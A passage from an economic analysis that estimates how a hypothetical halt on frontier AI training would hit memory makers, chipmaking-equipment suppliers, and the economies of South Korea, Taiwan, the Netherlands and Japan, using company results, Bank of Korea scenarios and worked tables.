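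Demand for ordinary DRAM would also fall, because AI racks contain a lot of it. Counterpoint says that each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks comes with 1.5 TB of ordinary DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation, and that AI systems now have about two GPUs for every CPU. Two Rubin GPUs together carry 576 GB of HBM. Each cancelled rack would therefore reduce orders for ordinary DRAM by about two and a half times as many gigabytes as orders for HBM.

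Contract prices, which large customers negotiate with the makers, were still rising in late 2026. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $45 in July and $51 in November. A 10% fall from the November price would undo most of that increase, and a 30% fall would lower the price to about $36.

It is hard to say which is more likely, but small changes in supply or demand can change memory prices a lot. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, reports that makers shipped 14% more NAND than a year earlier and earned about five times as much from it. The average price must therefore have more than quadrupled. Buyers paid because a server is useless without memory and the makers could not quickly produce more. If supply exceeded demand, the difficulty of adjusting output would hurt the makers instead. Factories cost nearly as much to run half empty as full, so makers tend to cut prices before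 output.

This makes memory makers' total exposure to AI hard to define. A phone maker that buys LPDDR for its handsets pays several times last year's price because AI data centres are competing for the same wafers.

### What a price fall does to profit

Suppose a company sells 10% less memory and gets 30% less for each unit. Its revenue falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of what it was. If none of its costs fall, the result depends on how profitable it was to begin with, as SK Hynix's accounts for the third quarters of 2026 and 2025 show:

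| Trillions of won | 2026, actual | 2026, after the fall | 2025, actual | 2025, after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 104.6 | 65.9 | 24.4 | 15.4 |
| Operating costs | 21.3 | 21.3 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Operating profit | 83.3 | 44.6 | 11.4 | 2.3 |
| Operating margin | 80% | 68% | 47% | 15% |

The same shock would have cut SK Hynix's profit by 79% in 2025 but would cut it by 46% in 2026. Even after that cut, the company would earn almost four times what it actually earned in the third quarter of 2025.

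Profit depends much more on price than on volume. In the 2026 quarter, it would drop by 31.4 trillion won if only the price fell and by 10.5 trillion won if only the volume fell.

Assuming that all costs are fixed makes little difference at such a high margin. Depreciation was only 4.3 trillion won of the 21.3 trillion in costs, and some of the rest, such as materials and electricity, would fall with output. But if half of those other costs varied with output, the company would save less than 1 trillion won.

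If SK Hynix's volume fell by 10%, its prices would have to fall by 77% before it made an operating loss. That margin of safety will shrink if the company builds factories for demand that does not arrive. It plans to invest much more in 2027 than in 2026, and Samsung raised its capital spending for 2026 by 31.7 trillion won to 84.4 trillion.

### The loss in dollars

At the third quarter's rate, the two companies would sell $734 billion of memory a year. About $666 billion of that would come from products other than HBM, so each 1% fall in the prices of those products would cost the companies $6.7 billion a year. A 4% fall would cost them as much as all the HBM sales lost in the middle case.

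The table applies price falls only to these other products, because both companies have already agreed HBM prices for 2027 with their main customers. The price falls are assumptions chosen to show the scale of the loss:

| Billions of dollars in the first year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI chip purchases | 25% | 39% | 60% |
| HBM sales cancelled | 0 | 27 | 41 |
| Share of that production resold as ordinary DRAM | – | half | none |
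| HBM sales lost after resale | 0 | 13 | 41 |
| Assumed fall in other memory prices | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Sales lost to lower prices | 33 | 67 | 200 |
| **Halt loss** | **33** | **80** | **241** |
| Halt loss as a share of memory sales | 5% | 11% | 33% |

In the low case, the backlog of HBM requests is real and other customers buy every cancelled stack. In the high case, growth in inference also slows, as in the high case for TSMC.

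The middle loss is more than four times TSMC's $18 billion, although HBM makes up only 9% of the two companies' memory sales. TSMC sells most of its output at prices it negotiates for each customer's own design, but DRAM from one maker can usually replace DRAM from another, so extra supply lowers the price for all makers.

Nearly all the lost sales would be lost profit. The two companies' chip businesses earn about $570 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, and the loss would take 14% of that in the middle case and 42% in the high case. These estimates are based on record prices. If prices fell before a halt, the same percentages would mean smaller losses in dollars, but those losses could do more harm because the companies would have less profit to absorb them, as in the 2023 memory slump.

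Samsung would lose more dollars from a general fall in memory prices, because it sells more ordinary memory. SK Hynix depends more on HBM, which makes up 13% of its sales, compared with about 7% of Samsung's memory sales.

### What could limit the fall

Inference would still require memory. SK Hynix is developing products to move key-value caches that outgrow HBM to cheaper memory and storage. The company expects this to create new demand for NAND, which a training-only halt would not affect.

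Samsung expects the memory shortage to last into 2028, and SK Hynix through 2030. Both want to reassure investors, but Counterpoint also expects supply to stay tight because most major new factories will not start production until 2028. SK Hynix says it has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM up to 2029, counting orders still under negotiation. Signed long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 and keep prices within an agreed range, which would slow a fall in prices.

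Phone and PC makers would buy some of the memory that data centres no longer needed. Their demand is weak partly because memory is so expensive. Samsung would also benefit as a buyer of memory. *삼성전자 "내년 실적 올해 넘는다"…HBM 완판에 2028년까지 공급난 전망* (이, 2026) reports that the division that makes its phones, televisions and appliances lost money for a second quarter in a row because of the cost of memory and other parts. The division had sales of 52.1 trillion won in the third quarter, so cheaper memory would recover part of what Samsung lost as a seller, though probably a small part.

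Both companies also plan to construct factory buildings early and install machines only as demand appears. If they kept to that plan during a halt, they could hold back new supply. The companies that sell them machines would then bear the cost.

### What could deepen it

Samsung and SK Hynix are expanding HBM production. Samsung's revenue from HBM4, the newest generation on sale, more than tripled in one quarter, and the company plans to start mass-producing its successor, HBM4E, in the first half of 2027. SK Hynix expects its new M15X plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026. A halt in 2027 would come just after this expansion, so the companies would have more production to switch back to ordinary memory.

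Each lost HBM order would also free capacity for more ordinary DRAM than before. 이, in *[컨콜] 삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 부족 2028년까지*, quotes Samsung's Kim Jae-june as saying that HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, need larger chips and more layers of wiring, so makers give up more ordinary DRAM to produce them. Kim gave this as a reason to expect a long shortage, but if HBM orders fell, the same trade-off would ease the shortage.

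Chinese manufacturers could add to the surplus. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, increased its share of world DRAM revenue from 5% to 9% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and its quarterly sales rose from about $2 billion to about $18 billion. TecnoAndroid's *CXMT scende al 9% nelle DRAM, Samsung accelera sulla produzione* (2026) attributes CXMT's earlier growth mainly to demand from Chinese companies and says that CXMT would need more factory capacity to keep growing as quickly. Yangtze Memory shipped about 50% more NAND than a year earlier and became the third-largest supplier by volume.

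CXMT's share had been 10% in the second quarter, and Counterpoint expected it to shrink further as the Korean companies sold more HBM4, which sells at a higher price. A halt would weaken that advantage, because SK Hynix and Samsung would have to sell more of the ordinary DRAM that CXMT also makes. If CXMT had built new factories by then, all three companies would be looking for enough orders to keep their factories busy at the same time.

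## The Netherlands and Japan: chipmaking equipment

A training-only halt would probably cut chipmakers' orders for advanced machines, many of them Dutch or Japanese, by a third to two-thirds in its first year. At the midpoint of that range, ASML would lose orders worth about 29% of its annual sales and Tokyo Electron about 24%. These shares are much larger than TSMC's 8% or the memory makers' 11%, but the equipment makers would lose much of the revenue a year or more after losing the orders.

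### Why machine orders fall further than chip orders

Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines, expands by 20% a year and replaces the 5% that wear out. It buys 25 machines a year. If demand for its chips stops growing, it makes as many chips as before but needs only the 5 replacements, so its machine orders fall by 80%. If growth merely slows from 20% to 10%, it buys 15 machines and orders fall by 40%, although it is selling more chips than ever. Economists call this the accelerator effect. Here it is called order amplification:

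Fall in orders = fall in growth rate / (old growth rate + replacement rate)

Chipmakers also buy machines to move to newer processes, whether or not they are expanding. If those purchases come to another 5 machines a year, total orders fall from 30 to 10, or by 67% instead of 80%.

A halt would slow chipmakers' growth but might not end it. The table below starts from 100 wafers of leading-edge output in 2026, 33 of them for AI, as in the middle estimate for TSMC. It assumes that without a halt, AI wafers would grow by 59% in 2027, in line with spending plans, and that other wafers grow by 10%, an invented figure. The three cases use the same falls in AI chip purchases as the TSMC estimate.

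| Per 100 wafers made in 2026 | No halt | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI chip purchases | – | 25% | 39% | 60% |
| AI wafers in 2027 | 52 | 39 | 32 | 21 |
| Other wafers in 2027 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Total | 126 | 113 | 106 | 95 |
| Machines needed, including 5 replacements | 31 | 18 | 11 | 0 |
| **Fall in machine orders** | – | **42%** | **66%** | **100%** |
| Fall if other customers take some freed wafers | – | 11% | 33% | 91% |

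In the middle case, wafer output is 16% below plan and machine orders are 66% below. In the high case, chipmakers have so many idle machines that they don't need replacements. The last row assumes, as the TSMC estimate does, that other customers take three-quarters, half or a tenth of the freed wafers.

We don't know how far chipmakers would expand for such customers, who might have bought only because wafers had become available or cheaper. The loss estimates below for ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore assume a 50% fall in orders, halfway between the two middle-case results.

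By the same arithmetic, machine orders would recover strongly in the second year if inference kept growing at its old pace. AI chip purchases would roughly double from their low first-year level, and chipmakers would need about as many machines as they had originally planned for that year, minus any already standing idle. If inference only doubled each year, machine orders in the second year would still be nearly half below plan.

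### What ASML and Tokyo Electron sell

Makers of logic and memory chips buy both ASML's lithography machines and Tokyo Electron's coating and etching machines. The ASML column comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Most of the Tokyo Electron column comes from *Tokyo Electron raises full-year guidance after strong Q2 results*, an Investing.com report that is a year older.

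| | ASML, July–September 2026 | Tokyo Electron, April–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | €11.7bn | ¥1,180bn |
| Machines for logic chips | 39% | 44% |
| Machines for memory | 33% | 28% |
| Service, upgrades, parts and other sales | 28% | 28% |
| China | 23% of machine sales | 34% of sales in the year to March 2026 |

The Chinese share for Tokyo Electron comes from Envalith's summary of the company's annual results. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026. It told investors in July that the extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips for the domestic market.

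Both companies are growing fast. ASML expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, up from €32.7 billion in 2025. Tokyo Electron forecasts ¥3.7 trillion for the year to March 2027, up 51%. RTTNews' *Tokyo Electron H1 Profit Jumps; Announces FY Outlook* (2026), which reports the forecast, attributes the growth so far to AI servers and AI-related investment by chipmakers. Tokyo Electron's finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto, saw "no signs that this is slowing down", according to Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026).

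Neither company reports its AI-driven machine sales separately. ASML (2026) expected its memory revenue to grow by 75% during the year and its advanced logic revenue by 25%. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said AI demand was making chipmakers add capacity even on their existing 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines.

Applied Materials, an American rival of Tokyo Electron, expects leading-edge logic, DRAM and advanced packaging to account for about 80% of the growth in equipment spending across the industry in 2026 and 2027. That figure is best treated as an upper limit on AI's share, since the same factories also make chips for phones and PCs.

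### The machines closest to HBM and packaging

Japan's smaller equipment makers depend more directly on HBM and packaging. One faulty chip can ruin a whole stack of HBM, so memory makers test the chips before joining them, using testers from Advantest. Large AI processors also take longer to test than simple chips. In a halt, customers could probably switch some testers to phone processors or ordinary memory, and would then put off buying new ones.

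Disco makes the grinders that thin each memory chip before stacking and the saws that cut wafers into chips. It is probably the most exposed of the well-known Japanese firms, because a stack of twelve chips needs far more thinning than a single chip in a phone. Disco also sells the blades and grinding wheels its machines use up, which would keep selling as long as customers kept the machines running.

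Tokyo Seimitsu competes with Disco and makes the probers that hold a wafer in place during testing. Quartr's *Tokyo Seimitsu (7729) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) reports that orders for the company's chipmaking equipment doubled in a year, driven by high-performance computing and generative AI. This is good evidence that AI matters to the testing and packaging business, but it does not show how much of the demand came from training.

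Lasertec's exposure is closer to ASML's. It makes machines that inspect the masks used in EUV lithography, so its sales depend on how many EUV lines chipmakers build and how many new chip designs they print. A halt would reduce the number of new lines but might have little effect on the number of new designs, since Nvidia, Google and Apple could all keep developing new processors.

### When orders fall and when revenue falls

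In the third quarter of 2024, ASML's net bookings (new orders for machines) fell to €2.6 billion from €5.6 billion the quarter before, while its sales of €7.5 billion beat its own forecast (ASML, 2024). Sales then rose by 16% in 2025. The weak quarter for orders did little harm because a few large customers place most of the orders and can easily sign a quarter later. A halt to frontier AI training would reduce ASML's revenue only if orders stayed low for longer.

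ASML also had an order backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, including €25.5 billion for EUV machines. The total backlog would cover more than fourteen months of machine sales at the 2026 rate. By July 2026, ASML had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028.

If a halt began in January 2027, ASML would therefore lose orders almost at once but could keep delivering machines through most of the year. The larger fall in machine revenue would come in 2028. Revenue could fall sooner if customers asked to postpone deliveries, and ASML would find it hard to refuse the largest of them. But in October ASML said its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, so some chipmakers would take their machines anyway rather than risk a long wait for another place in the queue.

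Sales of upgrades would react much faster. Chipmakers buy upgrades to get more wafers out of machines they already own, and many are software that installs quickly. In July, ASML forecast that its service and upgrade business would grow by over 30% in 2026. An October report, 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高* (2026), put the growth at about 50%, which would take the business from €8.2 billion to about €12.3 billion. Routine servicing would continue during a halt, but chipmakers with idle machines would have no reason to pay to make them faster.

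Upgrades to existing machines could also replace some of the remaining orders. ASML raised the output of its current EUV model from 220 wafers an hour to 230 at some customers, a gain of about 4.5%. In the middle case, chipmakers need 6% more capacity, so upgrades of that size could supply most of it.

Tokyo Electron has less protection from its order queue. Its sales fell 16.1% in one quarter in the spring of 2025, while the chip market as a whole was growing. Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2025) attributes the fall to a temporary pause in customers' investment. *Tokyo Electron FQ1-26 Results* (2025), a post on an investors' forum, puts the company's sales of DRAM machines at $693 million that quarter, down from an average of about $1.2 billion in the previous two quarters. The post is a weak source for exact figures, but order amplification would produce a fall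 of that kind when memory makers stop expanding for a few months.

Tokyo Seimitsu's orders also exceed its sales, though by less than ASML's do. In April–June 2026 it took orders worth ¥65.8 billion and recorded sales of ¥36.7 billion. Orders rose 83% from a year earlier, while sales rose 19%. Those orders equalled less than two quarters of sales, which suggests that if orders fell, revenue would fall within the same year.

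Outsiders might not notice a fall in ASML's orders immediately. ASML (2025) listed net bookings of €5.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, but ASML (2026) lists no quarterly bookings for 2026. Orders at the Japanese companies, or what TSMC and the memory makers say about their own investment, could give an earlier signal.

### The loss in sales

The next table estimates the loss by subtracting service and upgrades, then machines sold to China, from each company's forecast sales. It assumes that China's share of machine sales equals its share of total sales. The table excludes machines for China because Chinese chipmakers buy largely to supply their domestic market and many of their plants make older kinds of chip, though a treaty that bound China could reduce those purchases too.

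| | ASML | Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast sales, current year | €44.5bn | ¥3,700bn |
| – service, upgrades and other sales | €12.3bn | ¥1,036bn |
| – machines for China | €6.4bn | ¥908bn |
| Machine sales exposed to a halt | €25.8bn | ¥1,756bn |
| Halt loss if orders fall by a third | €8.6bn (19%) | ¥585bn (16%) |
| **Halt loss if orders fall by half** | **€12.9bn (29%)** | **¥878bn (24%)** |
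| Halt loss if orders fall by two-thirds | €17.2bn (39%) | ¥1,171bn (32%) |

The percentages are shares of each company's total sales. The losses are orders that would be lost in the first year of a halt, and the matching revenue would disappear later, especially at ASML. If ASML's service and upgrade sales also fell back to their 2025 level, the middle estimate of its loss would rise to €17 billion. That is pessimistic, because each new EUV machine adds to the servicing ASML provides.

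Equipment makers' orders would probably fall early, because a chipmaker can cancel an expansion before anything else. They would also lose a larger percentage than TSMC or the memory makers. But their revenue would hold up longer and their dollar losses would be smaller, so the figures only partly support the common claim that equipment makers are hit first and hardest. The middle estimate is a loss of about $14 billion for ASML and $6 billion for Tokyo Electron, compared with $18 billion for TSMC and $80 billion for the two Korean companies.

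New chip technology would also give equipment makers some protection. TSMC is preparing its 1.4-nanometre process, and newer kinds of DRAM need more EUV steps per wafer. A training-only halt would allow this work. Samsung and TSMC also committed during the third quarter to ASML's next generation of EUV machines, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Chipmakers could still slow these programmes if their profits fell.

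Government-backed factories would help much less. Governments subsidise them mainly to secure a domestic supply of chips, so construction might continue through a slump. But Taiwan, South Korea, China and the United States bought 99% of ASML's machines in the third quarter of 2026. That leaves at most 1% for Japan, where the government is funding a new chipmaker, Rapidus. The United States accounted for 13%, and only some of that went to subsidised plants.

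A halt would also interrupt ASML's expansion. The company plans to ship about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026, then increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. If it could build 85 machines in a year but sold only 65, the other 20 would have been worth almost €5 billion, at about €240 million each.

Demand can change faster than these plans. In October 2025, ASML said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to be lower than 2025's. By January it forecast €34–39 billion, and by the following October €44–45 billion. If the company is right about the cause, AI raised the forecast by about €8 billion in nine months, and a halt could lower the forecast for later years just as quickly.

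### Materials follow output

Japan's suppliers of silicon wafers and photoresist, such as Shin-Etsu and JSR, would lose much less, because factories use up these materials every day, even when they aren't expanding. In the middle case, leading-edge factories would use 16% less material than planned but 6% more than in 2026. If other customers took half of the freed wafers, the shortfall would be 8%.

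Silicon suppliers also have some protection because cars, phones and household appliances contain chips made on their wafers. Memory makers would still need wafers if they switched from HBM to ordinary DRAM.

The fall could be steeper at first if chipmakers used up their stocks of wafers and photoresist before ordering more, which would reduce suppliers' sales for a quarter or two even if output held steady. The initial fall could also be steeper for Ibiden, which makes the boards under AI chip packages. It is much less protected than a wafer maker because each AI package needs a large, complex board that a phone processor could not use.

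### How large the loss is for each country

ASML's forecast sales equal nearly 4% of Dutch GDP, which is roughly €1.2 trillion. Gross profit is a better rough measure of the company's weight in the economy, because sales include the value of the many parts it buys abroad, such as mirrors from Zeiss. At ASML's gross margin of 56%, losing €12.9 billion in sales would cut gross profit by about €7 billion, or 0.6% of Dutch GDP.

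Japan's economy is much larger, at about ¥650 trillion. If Tokyo Electron accounts for half of the country's sales of chipmaking machines, a rough assumption, and the other firms lost the same share of their sales as it did, the industry would lose about ¥1.8 trillion in sales. Tokyo Electron's guidance for the first half of its financial year, reported in Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2026 earnings summary*, implies a gross margin of about 46%. At that margin, the industry would lose about ¥0.8 trillion in gross profit, or a little over 0.1% of Japan's GDP.

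The Netherlands would thus lose about five times as much as Japan from the fall in machine sales, relative to the size of each economy. The Dutch loss would be concentrated in one company and its suppliers around Eindhoven. Japan's would be spread over many firms, some of which would keep selling wafers and photoresist to the same factories.

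## What economic models say about national losses

Chips made up 51.8% of South Korea's exports in November 2026, or $62.98 billion out of $121.64 billion (The Straits Times, *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom*, 2026). Their share was about 10% between 2002 and 2010 and only 23% in the first nine months of 2025 (김, *한은 "美 관세충격 덮은 반도체 호황, 수출 의존도 23%까지 확대*, 2025). The November figure excludes solid-state drives, a memory product that Korean trade statistics count under computers. Computer exports rose fivefold in a year.

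A few products and customers account for most of the growth in South Korea's exports. The Bank of Korea calculates that four memory-related products provided about 77% of the increase between 2023 and the year to June 2026. The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026) adds that Taiwan links Korean chipmakers to their American customers, which exposes the whole Korean economy to changes in US investment.

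Taiwan's statistics office forecast in August that the island would export $903.6 billion of goods in 2026 and $1.07 trillion in 2027. It expected the economy to grow by 11.05% in 2026 and 6.04% in 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high* (2026). At their late-2026 rate, TSMC's sales equal about a fifth of the 2027 export forecast. For the Netherlands and Japan, the table compares sales of chipmaking machines with total goods exports of roughly €700 billion and ¥110 trillion a year.

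| Country | What the share measures | Share of goods exports |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | All chip exports, November 2026 | 52% |
| Taiwan | TSMC's sales | 20% |
| Netherlands | ASML's sales | 6% |
| Japan | Sales of chipmaking machines | 7% |

Only the Korean figure is a true export share. The others compare company sales with exports, and the Japanese one assumes that Tokyo Electron makes half of the country's chipmaking machines. The 20% figure for Taiwan leaves out servers, so Taiwan's total AI exposure is much larger.

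### The Bank of Korea's scenarios

The Bank of Korea has made several estimates of how an AI slowdown would affect South Korea's economy. None of its scenarios involves a ban on training, but its figures are the closest official estimates of the damage a ban might do.

| Published | What goes wrong | Effect on growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Investors decide AI spending is excessive, and chip exports stop growing | −0.1 in 2026, −0.3 in 2027 |
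| August 2026 | Large technology companies slow their AI spending | −0.1 in 2026, −0.4 in 2027 |
| October 2026 | US technology companies slow their spending, and chip prices fall by 10% | −0.4 in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Delayed AI investment, tighter finance and more Chinese memory, all together | −0.7 in 2027, −0.9 in 2028 |

The 2025 estimate comes from 김 (2025), in *AI 달렸다…한은 "반도체 수출 올해만큼 늘면 내년 2.0% 성장"*, and the August estimate from 임 and 이 (2026), in *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체…한은 "내년 상반기까지 호황"*. The August estimate is the closest the Bank of Korea has come to isolating AI investment. In that estimate's scenario, companies take longer to make money from AI, borrowing becomes more expensive, and they cut back considerably.

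In October's exercise, given in a written answer to the lawmaker Ahn Do-geol, the Bank of Korea estimated that chip exports in 2027 would be $50 billion to $100 billion below earlier forecasts. The Straits Times' *Bank of Korea warns country's chip exports could fall*, a Reuters report, puts combined spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $40 billion in 2025, $80 billion in 2026 and $110 billion in 2027. These spending figures are almost certainly ten times too small. Four of the five companies together planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, and the credit-rating agency Moody's expects the five and CoreWeave to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026).

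The export loss figure does not seem to contain the same error. At November's rate, South Korea sells $756 billion of chips a year, so a 10% price cut alone would cost it about $76 billion. The effect on growth is the same as in August, so the Bank may have restated the August scenario in dollars. The two estimates should probably count as one.

The November report combines three shocks. In that scenario, memory prices would be 15% below the Bank's main forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028, according to *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러* (홍, 2026). Growth would be 3.4% instead of 4.1% in 2027 and 2.1% instead of 3.0% in 2028, leaving the economy about 1.5% smaller by 2028 than in the main forecast. Exports would still exceed $1 trillion in 2027 but fall to around $900 billion in 2028.

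This bad scenario is fairly mild. Growth in 2027 would be 3.4%, still above the 2.9% that the Bank had forecast in August without any shock. Between August and November, the Bank raised its 2027 forecast by 1.2 points because of the chip boom and its effects on the rest of the economy, and the three shocks together would remove only 0.7 points of that increase.

If AI investment alone subtracts 0.4 points, as in August, it accounts for a little over half of the 0.7. This is a rough estimate because the Bank gave chips a larger weight in the November forecast.

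### Why growth figures miss most of the loss

South Korea's GDP was about 2,600 trillion won in 2025, according to 세계일보's *2027년 ‘반도체 머니’ 풀리면 인플레 압박… 선제적 돈줄 죄기* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it grew by 21.9% before adjusting for inflation, and chips accounted for 70% of the increase, according to IntelliNews' *Bank of Korea flags semiconductor inflation risks* (2026). If GDP grew at that rate all year, it would reach about 3,200 trillion won, or $2.4 trillion.

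Losing $50 billion to $100 billion of exports would therefore cost South Korea 2 to 4% of GDP, but the Bank expects growth to fall by only 0.4 percentage points. Most of the difference comes from how statisticians measure growth.

Real GDP measures how much a country produces, with price changes removed. Suppose a country makes 100 memory chips, exports them for $4 each, and produces $600 of everything else. Its GDP is $1,000. The next year it makes the same things, but the chip price halves to $2. Statisticians value the second year's output at the first year's prices, so real GDP is still $1,000. But the chips now pay for $200 of imports instead of $400, so the country can afford a fifth less overall.

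Real gross domestic income (GDI) reflects that loss because it adjusts real GDP for the terms of trade, meaning how much a country can import for a given amount of exports. In the example, real GDI falls from $1,000 to $800.

The reverse has happened in South Korea. GDI rose by 13.2% in the first quarter of 2026 and 15.7% in the second, according to The Korea Times' *Korea likely to continue solid growth driven by robust chip exports* (2026). Real GDP grew by only 3.8% over the half-year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's chip boom poised to lift consumer spending next year*. About three-quarters of the rise in real income thus came from better prices.

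South Korea's export income also depends heavily on chip prices. The Bank of Korea assumes that the volume of chip exports is growing by a little over 20% in 2026, but their value nearly tripled in the first ten months, according to Head Topics' *한국은행 기준금리 인상, 내년 성장률 4%대로 상향 조정*. So the average price must have more than doubled. If a halt pushed prices back down, the country would lose income almost as fast as it had gained it, even if its factories made as many chips as before.

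Real GDP would still fall a little, because chipmakers with lower profits would build fewer factories and their employees would spend less.

South Korea's growth would fall much further if the factories also cut output. The Bank of Korea weights each industry by its share of the economy in the previous year, so high chip prices in 2026 have raised the weight of chips in the 2027 growth calculation. Makers of computers, electronics and optical equipment, including chips, accounted for 9% of the economy in 2025 and 24.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 세계일보's *한은, 수출 1조달러 달성에 올해 성장률 3.9%·내년 4.1%로 대폭 상향* (2026). At a weight of 20%, a 10% cut in output would directly take 2 percentage points off growth.

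By a 2023 rule of thumb from the Korean Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a 10% fall in chip exports would cut growth by 0.64 percentage points (박, 2023, *상의 “반도체 수출 10% 감소하면 국내 경제성장률 0.64%P 떨어져*). That is more than the Bank's 0.4, even though chips were then a smaller part of the economy and exports depended far less on them. This is probably because the Bank's scenario works mainly through prices.

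South Korea would probably lose a lot of income but little measured growth in the first months of a halt, because memory makers usually cut prices before they cut output. If Samsung and SK Hynix instead held back supply to protect prices, they would keep more of their income, but measured growth would be lower.

### Profits, taxes and wages

Bank of Korea governor Shin Hyun-song said Korean chipmakers' operating profits will approach 700 trillion won in 2026. *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (Lee, 2026) puts that at more than a fifth of national income. Shin said the money would reach the rest of the economy through corporate taxes, dividends and investment.

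A halt would reduce the tax revenue South Korea expects. The middle estimate of the memory makers' lost sales was $80 billion, or about 107 trillion won, nearly all of which would have been profit. If the companies pay tax at 25% (an assumed rate that ignores investment credits), the government would lose about 27 trillion won, or 0.8% of GDP. Much of that loss would come the following year, when companies settle their final tax bills, so a halt in January 2027 could still be reducing revenue in 2028.

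The Bank expects rising corporate tax revenue to help pay for transfers to households. It also expects spending to rise because of the large bonuses that Samsung and SK Hynix have promised their staff. The tax revenue and the bonuses would both shrink with the companies' profits. Foreign investors would also bear some of the loss, because they own a large part of both companies.

Many households would not notice a halt immediately, because little of the chip money has reached them. Private consumption fell by 0.2% in the third quarter of 2026 while the economy grew by 1.0%. KDI, a government-funded research institute, also found that the boom was slow to spread to households (KDI, 2026). For households, a halt early in 2027 would mostly mean missing the rise in spending that the Bank expects that year.

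One profit forecast is far gloomier than anything from the central bank. Korea Investors Service, a credit-rating agency, said in December that even if AI investment slowed, Samsung and SK Hynix would together make nearly 200 trillion won of operating profit in 2027. The agency meant this as reassurance, but the two companies' chip businesses earned 190 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A total of 200 trillion won for a full year would be nearly three-quarters below that rate, a drop equal to about 17% of GDP. Either the agency is assuming that memory prices will collapse, or one of the two profit figures is labelled with the wrong period.

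### The loss as a share of GDP

The earlier company estimates allow a rough comparison of all four economies, with Taiwan's GDP rounded to $1 trillion.

| Country | Loss counted | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Memory makers' sales | 1.4% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Taiwan | TSMC's sales and server assemblers' value added | 1.3% | 2.6% | 7% |
| Netherlands | ASML's gross profit | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
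| Japan | Equipment makers' gross profit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These direct losses exclude the business that suppliers and shops would lose in turn, and the factory construction that chipmakers would cancel. Cancelling construction would reduce GDP by less than the amount cut, because much of that money would have gone on imported machines. Much of the Dutch loss would come only in the second year, because ASML would still have a backlog of orders to fill.

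In the middle case, Taiwan would lose less income than South Korea but probably more real GDP growth, because TSMC would have idle packaging lines and the assemblers would build fewer servers. If the whole 2.6% loss were lost output, growth in 2027 would fall from the statistics office's forecast of 6% to about 3.5%. In the high case, the economy would shrink by about 1%.

South Korea could also grow at about 3.5% in the middle case, though with much more damage to incomes. Neither country would be in recession. The Bank of Korea could also help by lowering its interest rate, which it had just raised to 3.25% to contain inflation.

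### How closely a halt resembles these shocks

The October scenario best matches the first year of a halt. Its export loss of $50 billion to $100 billion is close to the $80 billion estimated for the memory makers. The similarity of the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations assume a 10% fall in prices, though the $80 billion estimate applies it only to memory other than HBM.

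In the Bank's scenarios, however, companies invest less because AI services are slow to make money, not because training has stopped. AI services would keep their paying customers if only training stopped, so demand for inference should be stronger than in those scenarios, at least at first.

A halt would also hit sooner than the Bank's November scenario, in which the combined shock builds slowly, with memory prices 15% below forecast in the first year and 51% below in the second. After a halt, chip purchases would fall furthest in the first year and, if inference kept growing, partly recover in the second. The scenario is therefore probably too mild for the first year of a halt and too harsh for the second. It would fit the second year better if a halt also led lenders to tighten credit, since tighter finance is one of the scenario's three shocks.

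The third shock, extra Chinese memory, does not depend on a halt. A committee of the National Academy of Engineering of Korea expects CXMT to raise its share of the world DRAM market from 9% in 2025 to 17% in 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea may have just one year to defend its memory chip lead*. BNP Paribas thinks memory prices could start to fall by mid-2027, according to the same newspaper's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* (2026). In its main forecast, the Bank of Korea expects the country's current-account surplus to shrink from $540 billion in 2027 to $360 billion in 2028, although it expects chip volumes to keep growing. If prices fell after a halt in 2027, some of the fall would have happened without it.

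Given these differences, a halt would probably reduce South Korea's growth by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the first year and its national income by about 3%.

The growth estimate could easily be too low, because forecasters have badly underestimated how strongly these economies respond to AI in a boom and may also underestimate the effect of a bust. In December 2025, Taiwan's central bank forecast growth of 3.67% for 2026, a third of what the statistics office expected eight months later. The International Monetary Fund projected in April that South Korea would grow at an annual rate of 1.8% in the first quarter, but the actual rate was 7.5%. Across South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, growth beat the Fund's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF*. The OECD forecast 1.9% growth for South Korea in 2027, less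 than half the Bank of Korea's latest figure.

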